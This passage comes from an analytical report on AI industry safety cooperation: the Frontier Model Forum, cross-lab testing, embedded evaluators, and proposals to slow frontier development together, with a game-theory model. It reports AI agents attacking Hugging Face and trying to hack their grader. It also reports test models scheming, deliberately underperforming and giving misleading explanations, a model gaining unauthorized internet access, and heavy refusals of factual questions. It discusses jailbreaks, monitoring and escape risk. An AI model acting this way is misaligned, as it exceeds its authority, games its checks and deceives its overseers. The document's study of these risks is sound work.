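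By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had five workstreams: biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks that companies use to manage the most severe risks. The workstreams mainly produce documents. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026.

The biology group has come closest to a common standard. Company staff and outside specialists classified the tests that developers use and proposed three levels of disclosure for the results: public, limited to trusted experts, and private. In May 2025 the Forum described an emerging agreement on when a model's biological abilities should lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards.

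The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropists set up with about $12 million. The fund has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio develop a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that show they can develop or deploy frontier models, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. But its published mandates don't include inspecting members, making them adopt a recommended practice or stopping them from releasing a model. The Forum told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

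Some important developers do not belong to the Forum. The members it named that month did not include SpaceX's AI division or any Chinese company.

### The agreement to share information

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tried some informal exchanges, such as helping to alert researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

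The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak or a way of corrupting the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. A company might share an attacker's identity or methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, including help with biological weapons, hacking, and acting without human direction.

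An exchange has four steps:

1. **Discovery.** A company finds something that fits one of the categories.
2. **A decision to share.** The company chooses whether to tell the others. The Forum cannot demand the information.
3. **Transfer.** The information goes to other members through a confidential system, which the Forum designed to protect trade secrets and stay within antitrust law.
4. **Limited use.** Recipients may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as repairing a weakness, improving detection or testing their own models.

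The last step addresses the problem that divided the partners of Joint Interagency Task Force South after the boat strikes, because the Forum's members agreed on permitted uses before they began. However, the Forum has not described publicly how it would detect a violation or what would happen to the company responsible. A tip about a rival's new capability could influence a research team's priorities without leaving an obvious trace.

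In February 2026 the Forum said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology and cybersecurity that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum's *Progress Update* announced plans for a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. Three months later the Forum still described this expansion as future work.

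The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, credits the exchanges with practical safety improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of reports, an example of a fixed weakness or each company's share of the contributions. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed example could help attackers. But the only public evidence that the agreement works comes from the organisation that runs it. A useful measure would be how often a report from one company led another to fix the same weakness before anyone exploited it.

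The Forum also argued that companies would hold back information if taking part in an exchange could oblige them to report to a regulator. The argument is plausible, since lawyers would have a reason to review every message, but it also serves the companies' interests. If companies keep the exchange separate from official reporting, regulators need another way to learn about serious incidents.

### Detecting attempts to copy models

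In April 2026, news reports described a use of the Forum with a clear commercial benefit. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Collaborate to Combat Chinese AI Model Theft*, wrote that the three rivals were sharing information through the Forum about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company can legitimately distill its own models, but it can also send huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model and use the replies to build a cheaper imitation. The three companies wanted to detect distillation that broke their terms of service, especially by Chinese developers.

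The report relied on people familiar with the arrangement rather than a company announcement. But it fits with the Forum's own work, which includes a February issue brief on adversarial distillation.

This cooperation has a safety rationale, because an imitation may acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But each company also wants to protect its investment, and a copier that one company blocks may move to another, so the three would have a reason to share information even if none of them cared about safety. That commercial interest makes the arrangement more likely to last, but it also makes the arrangement poor evidence that the companies would cooperate when safety cost them sales.

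### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the models so that filters would not interrupt the tests. They published their findings in August.

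The results did not favour either company consistently:

- **Jailbreaks and misuse.** Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was more vulnerable, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025).
- **Scheming.** This means covertly working against what the developers or users want. Average rates were below 25%, and reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, as Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reported. Some models stated their intentions in their written reasoning. Others deliberately performed badly or produced misleading explanations.
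- **Refusals and errors.** In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes.
- **Overall alignment.** Anthropic's tests suggested that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4, VentureBeat reported.

Anthropic therefore published a result that favoured a competitor's model. The company also gave a good technical reason for working together. Researchers make so many choices when designing these scenarios that one team cannot explore all the useful possibilities. A rival's tests may reveal a weakness the developer never thought to look for.

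The exercise had important limits. The scenarios were artificial and deliberately extreme, so the percentages do not show how often models behaved this way in ordinary use. Each company knew its own models better than its rival's, which makes direct comparisons less reliable. Most importantly, the models were already on sale, so neither company could find a problem that might have delayed the other's release. The companies also did not have to act on each other's findings.

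There appears to have been no second round in 2026. The nearest equivalent was a pilot that an outside evaluator, METR, ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR is a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which examined between 16 February and 16 March the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape the companies' control. METR gave companies private reports, needed their approval to disclose confidential information and allowed them to leave the pilot quietly.

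METR appeals to the companies as an alternative to testing by a rival because it does not sell a competing model. But METR has no models to offer in return, so a company that gives it access does not gain access to a rival's work.

### Outside evaluators with desks inside

Embedded evaluators partly resemble liaison officers, because they work alongside the host company's staff and see information that outsiders normally cannot. But they do not represent another developer, as a liaison officer from OpenAI working at Anthropic would, and they cannot promise another developer's researchers or computing power to a joint project.

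In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators. These arrangements therefore began under public and political pressure, though no law required them.

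Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators could see this material and give the public their conclusions.

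Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, hundreds of times the Forum's annual revenue. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

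- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. It and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitoring.
- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, as it explained in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
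- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

### Who controls what the public sees

Anthropic gives METR broad access and cannot veto its reports. OpenAI sets a narrower scope for each evaluator. Under the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it lets evaluators publish their own conclusions but can ask for delays.

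| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with internal tools and company equipment | Limited to the material agreed for each assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments without a company veto. | Evaluators publish their own reports, but OpenAI can request a delay. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
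| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information. METR can disclose that it did so and whether important findings relied on that information. | OpenAI can seek the removal of confidential information. Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions. |

Apollo Research has the additional restriction that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

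Transluce negotiated the right to appeal disputes over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

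Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz also thought the programme fell short of the promise, but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

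Broad access has not guaranteed that the public sees the evidence. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

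The right to disclose redactions was valuable here because readers know how much is missing, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. Much depends on how METR interprets ambiguous evidence, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an evaluator could confirm or reject. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that developers cannot build shared safety standards on judgements that others cannot examine.

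Gyges (2026) is harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is evidence of some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The point about authority still stands, because METR can criticise a decision to continue but cannot reverse it.

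### Can METR give rivals a common picture?

An evaluator that works with several companies, such as METR, could notice patterns that no single company can see. If models at both Anthropic and OpenAI learned to evade monitoring in the same way, METR would have better grounds than either company for treating the evasion as a general problem. METR could also use similar methods at each company, which would make the results easier to compare.

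METR's confidentiality rules make this harder. METR (2026) divides information into six sensitivity levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The people who study OpenAI's training may therefore be unable to discuss it with the METR team at Anthropic. Companies would probably refuse access without such rules, since a careless conversation could reveal a valuable method to a competitor.

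The pilot in early 2026 shows that a limited common picture is possible. METR published one report on four rivals, and the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the report. The later assessment of Anthropic's research was harder to disclose because it concerned the company's speed of development, and information about how to develop models faster is often more useful to a competitor than information about whether safeguards work.

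Joint Interagency Task Force South could tell a foreign navy where to find a boat without naming the informant. METR can sometimes similarly publish a conclusion without the evidence. But a rival developer can't easily check METR's conclusion about Anthropic, while the navy could check the tip by looking for the boat. An evaluator that works with several companies can still provide comparable judgements and warn about common problems. To give the companies enough detail to make joint decisions, METR would need their permission to combine confidential findings and share an agreed version with all of them.

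### Why the companies share some things and withhold others

Exchanging threat reports is the only one of the five kinds of shared safety work that these companies appear to do together continuously. Two of them have publicly tested each other's models, once. The Forum has clarified how types of incident procedure differ, but it has not announced common deadlines for disclosing failures. Its recommended thresholds could become common standards, but for now each company decides whether and how to apply them. Binding rules may have to come from the planned Standards Authority. None of the Forum's workstreams covers the joint pacing of development.

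Cooperation is strongest when the danger comes from outsiders. A hacker who finds a successful jailbreak can try it on every company's model, so each company benefits from an early warning. Companies also benefit from warning each other about attempts to copy their models. They have much less reason to share information about capabilities of concern, because a company that reports a new ability may also reveal how far its research has advanced. The Forum has not published enough to show whether members share as much about these capabilities as they do about attacks.

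The cross-tests and embedded evaluators show that companies will sometimes accept embarrassment as well. In return, they can gain public trust, technical advice and perhaps some protection from stricter regulation. But they have kept control over what could harm them most. OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that were already available, and both companies can keep evaluators from publishing commercially sensitive evidence. Antitrust law also gives them reason to be cautious.

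### The five questions in the AI industry

| Question | The Forum | The 2025 cross-tests | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | The companies' representatives run the board. No common superior can decide for them. | OpenAI and Anthropic had to agree. | The host company has the last word on access. Transluce can appeal within OpenAI. |
| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | The Forum and its members write guidance, which members may ignore. The sharing agreement limits how recipients use information. | Each company chose its own tests and was free to ignore the other's findings. | The evaluator and the company agree on the scope and terms. Other developers are free to set different ones. |
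| Who controls the people and equipment? | Each company keeps its own. The Forum manages a small research fund. | Each company used its own testers and gave the other access to its models. | Evaluators answer to their own organisations. The company controls the models and internal systems. |
| Who can see what the others are doing? | Members see what the others choose to send. | Each company could examine the other's released models. | Evaluators see much more than a rival could, but cannot freely pass it on. |
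| What happens to a participant that leaves? | It would lose access to the reports. The Forum has announced no other penalty. | Either company could have stopped, at some cost to its reputation. | A company that ended the access would damage its credibility and might break a public pledge. |

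## The September 2026 proposal that AI developers slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly proposed on 12 September 2026 that AI developers slow down together. Several rivals supported him within days but announced no common limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have since separately slowed parts of their work.

The idea already had support inside the companies. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

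### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

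The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI, because milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

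Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models offer plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing depends heavily on this belief, since a delay is of little use if safety research does not advance during it.

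He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
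3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

When Amodei published the essay, only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic. He asked governments to require the same of other developers. The slowdown itself would come in the second step, which needed his competitors' consent.

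### Support from rivals and opposition from Nvidia

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (post reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He had been moving towards this position since July, when he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

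Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) also reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its development. Demis Hassabis of Google also expressed sympathy with Amodei's concerns, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*. Altman's reply was the most specific of the three, but it promised access for evaluators rather than a slower pace.

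Altman soon added that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Three days later, four consumers sued the developers over what they called an agreement to slow competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

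The most prominent dissenter in the industry was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells many of the chips developers use. In August Huang said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. He told CBS News that the United States should move as fast as it could without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*), and later called existential fears a "distraction" (Ruberry (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

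Huang's main argument is that safety is an engineering problem. At a conference in San Francisco where Amodei also spoke, he said that companies could manage the dangers with enough testing and could withhold any product they had failed to prove safe. He saw no need for new laws. Huang could still be right even though Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if developers slowed down. A bigger weakness is that his remedy concerns the release of products. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, so a decision not to sell the model would have come too late to prevent the attack.

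President Donald Trump also opposed the proposal and dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. A related complaint in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) was that developers wanted to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel".

Sacks was right that no law stops a company from delaying its own model, and two companies soon delayed theirs. But a company that delays can fall behind rivals that don't, and Amodei meant his second step to solve that problem.

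### Should the industry set its own pace?

David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepted that Amodei's concern was sincere but did not want Amodei to decide how to act on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead, and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published in his newsletter, he pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

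Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires their presence and can impose severe fines. He expected evaluators without that backing to become too close to their hosts, partly because Anthropic could offer them far higher salaries. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

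This objection is strong where an evaluator's access depends on the host's goodwill. It describes Amodei's long-term aims less well, because he asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. In November he also proposed letting the government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Karpf could still reply that Anthropic should have less influence over how legislators write those rules.

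Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed taking the decision away from companies and governments and giving it to a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity. A limit set by such an assembly might have more legitimacy than one set by a group of chief executives, but someone with authority over the developers would still have to enforce it.

### Comparison with a campaign plan

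Amodei called his proposal a plan, and it has some parts of a government campaign plan. It is clearest about who would do what. Companies would admit evaluators and agree on standards, evaluators would check compliance, and governments would remove legal obstacles and negotiate abroad.

The objective is much less definite. Amodei wanted to build AI at a "balanced rate", but developers had not agreed on what that rate was or how to measure it. Anton Leicht raised this problem three days after the essay appeared. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several things a standard could cover: models' abilities, the computing power companies use, or how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. Each choice would favour different companies. For example, a limit on computing power for research would most affect the developer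 with the most chips, while a limit on abilities would most affect the developer with the most capable models.

| Part of a campaign plan | Amodei's September essay | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up | The same, and prevent AI models from building their successors without human involvement |
| Division of labour | Companies, evaluators and governments each have a role | Legislators set rules, and a qualified agency can tighten some of them |
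| Sequence | Three steps, in a flexible order | A law based on five principles, with Anthropic trying some measures first |
| Measures | Evaluators check commitments, but there is no common limit to check | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones |
| Review | The three steps have no review dates | The agency could lengthen the waiting period |

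The civil-military plan for Afghanistan had two signatories and fixed review dates, which made it more complete than Amodei's essay. His rivals responded to the essay with short public statements, which committed them to much less than a signature would have.

However, the Afghan plan omitted troop numbers, and a joint document on AI could similarly omit the rate of progress. The document would need at least one numerical limit that could delay a valuable model.

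### What OpenAI and Anthropic did on their own

On 20 September, eight days after the essay, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed work on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

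OpenAI paused in response to an internal failure, regardless of what its rivals did, so the pause was not joint pacing. OpenAI had also paused training after the Hugging Face attack, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". At the end of September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, but released a successor in November.

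Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He argues that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and be no slower overall. That is plausible, but one company's troubled year is weak evidence for it, and a developer that has had no serious accidents might expect to lose more time by slowing down.

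Anthropic's steps followed a more deliberate plan. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Besides admitting evaluators, the company took two measures that directly affected its speed:

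- **A waiting period.** As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research and development. Amodei wants legislators to require 60 to 90 days, at least at first.
- **A delayed training run.** Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated how much time such measures might gain. The calculation used two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

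| Measure | Median delay estimated by Lifland |
|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks to the first milestone and 4 weeks to the second |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027, applied to every improvement in a model | About 2 months to the first milestone and 3.5–5 months to the second |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

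The six-week delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's other research continues. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it slows progress. They also fit a pattern from Iraq and Afghanistan, where agencies adjusted most readily when they had little to lose.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about what a stronger limit should measure. Amodei would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland expects that, given the present state of risk assessment, disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough will be unavoidable. A cap would probably be easier to audit, although it could slow harmless research.

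### A repeated game between two developers

Game theory can help explain when companies would keep a promise to slow down. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed safety as a collective action problem, in which every company might prefer that all of them be careful but could gain by being less careful than the others. The simple model below takes the same approach.

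Two developers decide each year whether to slow down or race. Each one's gain for the year depends on what both do:

- **T** is the gain from racing while the other slows down.
- **R** is the gain to each when both slow down.
- **P** is the gain to each when both race.

Each developer gets T from racing while the other slows down, R if both slow down, and P if both race. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so both would rather slow down together than race together, but each would do best by racing alone. If there were only one year, both would race, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

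The calculation changes when developers also consider future years. Let **d** be the weight a developer puts on next year. If d is 0.8, a gain next year is worth 80% of the same gain now. Let **q** be the chance each year that one developer catches the other cheating. Once that happens, both race permanently.

A developer that secretly races for one year gains an extra T − R. With probability q its rival finds out, and from the next year on it receives P instead of R. It then loses R − P every year. A loss of 1 in every future year has a present value of d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Slowing down is at least as good as cheating if the immediate gain is no larger than the expected loss:

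T − R ≤ q(R − P) × d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting the terms that contain d gives the condition:

d ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)]

A developer that plans to cheat for several years faces the same calculation each year, so the condition does not change.

Suppose that T is 10, R is 6 and P is 2. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A developer that cheats then gains an extra 4 this year and loses 4 in every year after discovery. For the agreement to hold when discovery is certain, d must be at least 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If the yearly chance of discovery is only 25%, d must be at least 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, which means the developers would have to care much more about the future.

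An authority that can impose fines makes cheating less attractive. If discovery is certain and a developer must pay a fine of 2 in the year it is caught, its immediate gain from cheating falls from 4 to 2. The threshold drops to 2/(2 + 4), or one third.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Lowest d without a fine | Lowest d with a fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
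| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The fine has little effect when discovery is unlikely. A fine of 4 would remove the immediate gain if discovery were certain, but it would have to be 16 if the chance of discovery were 25%. Evaluators and fines therefore work best together, which supports Karpf's point about bank supervisors.

Two developers can keep an agreement to slow down without a common superior if they value the future enough and can see what the other is doing. But they can punish cheating only by racing again, which also hurts the developer that punishes. A government could inspect companies without their consent, making cheating easier to detect, and could fine a company that cheats without ending the agreement for everyone else.

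Racing can also sustain itself, because a developer that expects its rival to race has no reason to slow down alone, however much it values the future. The companies therefore need a way to convince one another that they will all slow down. One leading developer has publicly said it expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same, as an article in Lawfare pointed out. If every company makes only that conditional promise, they still need to agree on when to begin. Public statements like Amodei's and Altman's can help them agree, but companies that discuss the details take a legal risk.

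The model also helps explain some of the disagreements. If Huang is right that speed and safety do not conflict, R may be no larger than P, in which case slowing down together would be pointless. If Parrack is right that accidents waste much of the time gained by rushing, T is lower than it appears, and the agreement would be easier to keep.

### More developers and a decisive lead

The real industry has more than two frontier developers. With five, each one has to trust four others, and cheating by one could cause all of them to resume racing. The developers in the model may also miss cheating, but they never see it where there is none. In practice, a company might improve quickly because of a clever idea, and its rivals might wrongly conclude that it had broken the agreement.

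A decisive lead would be even more damaging. In the model, both developers receive the same P once they race, so the one that cheats gains no lasting advantage. If its head start instead let it earn 5 a year after discovery, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, even if discovery were certain. If it could earn 6 or more, the threat of a renewed race would not deter it at all. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead plausible, because a company with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner.

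In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied a race of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI and can save time by neglecting safety. They found that additional teams can increase the danger. Better information about each team's capability can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks.

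That result need not conflict with the value of a high q, because the two concern different kinds of information. Developers need to know whether a rival is keeping its promise, but they can often do without knowing how close it is to a breakthrough, and may behave more safely if they don't know. Evaluators could report on compliance and keep the details of a company's progress confidential, much as METR already withholds some of what it learns at Anthropic. This would be harder if the agreed limit were a level of ability, because a report that a company had reached the limit would also reveal its progress.

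### Chinese developers and the American lead

Chinese developers are the most important ones outside the proposed slowdown. Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He warned that if they slowed by more, China could use the resulting advantage to dominate democracies militarily.

The same problem appears in the model if an outsider takes business from the two developers while they slow down. If this reduced R from 6 to 4 and changed nothing else, the threshold when discovery is certain would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If R fell to 2, slowing down together would be no better than racing.

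How much American companies can slow down depends on whether their lead in research or in computing power matters more. Parrack estimates that the US is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much computing power. A leading American developer has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. The American developer could use part of that advantage for safety work and still keep up. But this argument assumes export controls continue to limit China's supply of chips. It would also be weaker if China combined its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

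In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the idea of a single lead, because a country could have the best language model and still be behind in robots, drones or the number of factories that use AI. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and could provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

Lifland agrees with Amodei that China limits what American companies can do alone, but he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.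 Much of their disagreement is about whether making advanced AI safe will take a year or two or considerably longer.

China's foreign ministry first responded by dismissing the calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this position could change if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The two governments have since taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help them share warnings, but it does not limit how fast either country's developers work.

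In his second essay, Amodei also supported using export controls to put pressure on China. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Restricting chips may lengthen the American lead and so allow more time for slowing down. It may also make an agreement harder to reach because, according to Singer, China's reaction stems partly from fear that the United States wants to contain its economy.

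### Answering the five questions for joint pacing

| Question | Among American developers | Between American and Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | No existing body can set a common pace. Congress could give an agency that power. | Nobody has authority over both. Their governments would have to negotiate. |
| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | Amodei wrote the proposal. It bound only Anthropic, and only to admit evaluators, until OpenAI promised to do the same. | There is no joint plan, and Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down. |
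| Who controls the people and equipment? | Each company controls its own researchers, models and computing power. | The same is true, although the US government can restrict exports of chips. |
| Who can see what the others are doing? | Evaluators can see inside some companies. Rivals mostly depend on what the evaluators may publish. | Neither country's developers can inspect the other's. Amodei acknowledged that verification would be difficult. |
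| What happens to a participant that leaves? | It could gain ground. Its rivals' main response would be to race as well. | A Chinese developer that never joined could gain ground while American companies slowed down. |

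## Buist v. Anthropic: antitrust law and joint safety plans

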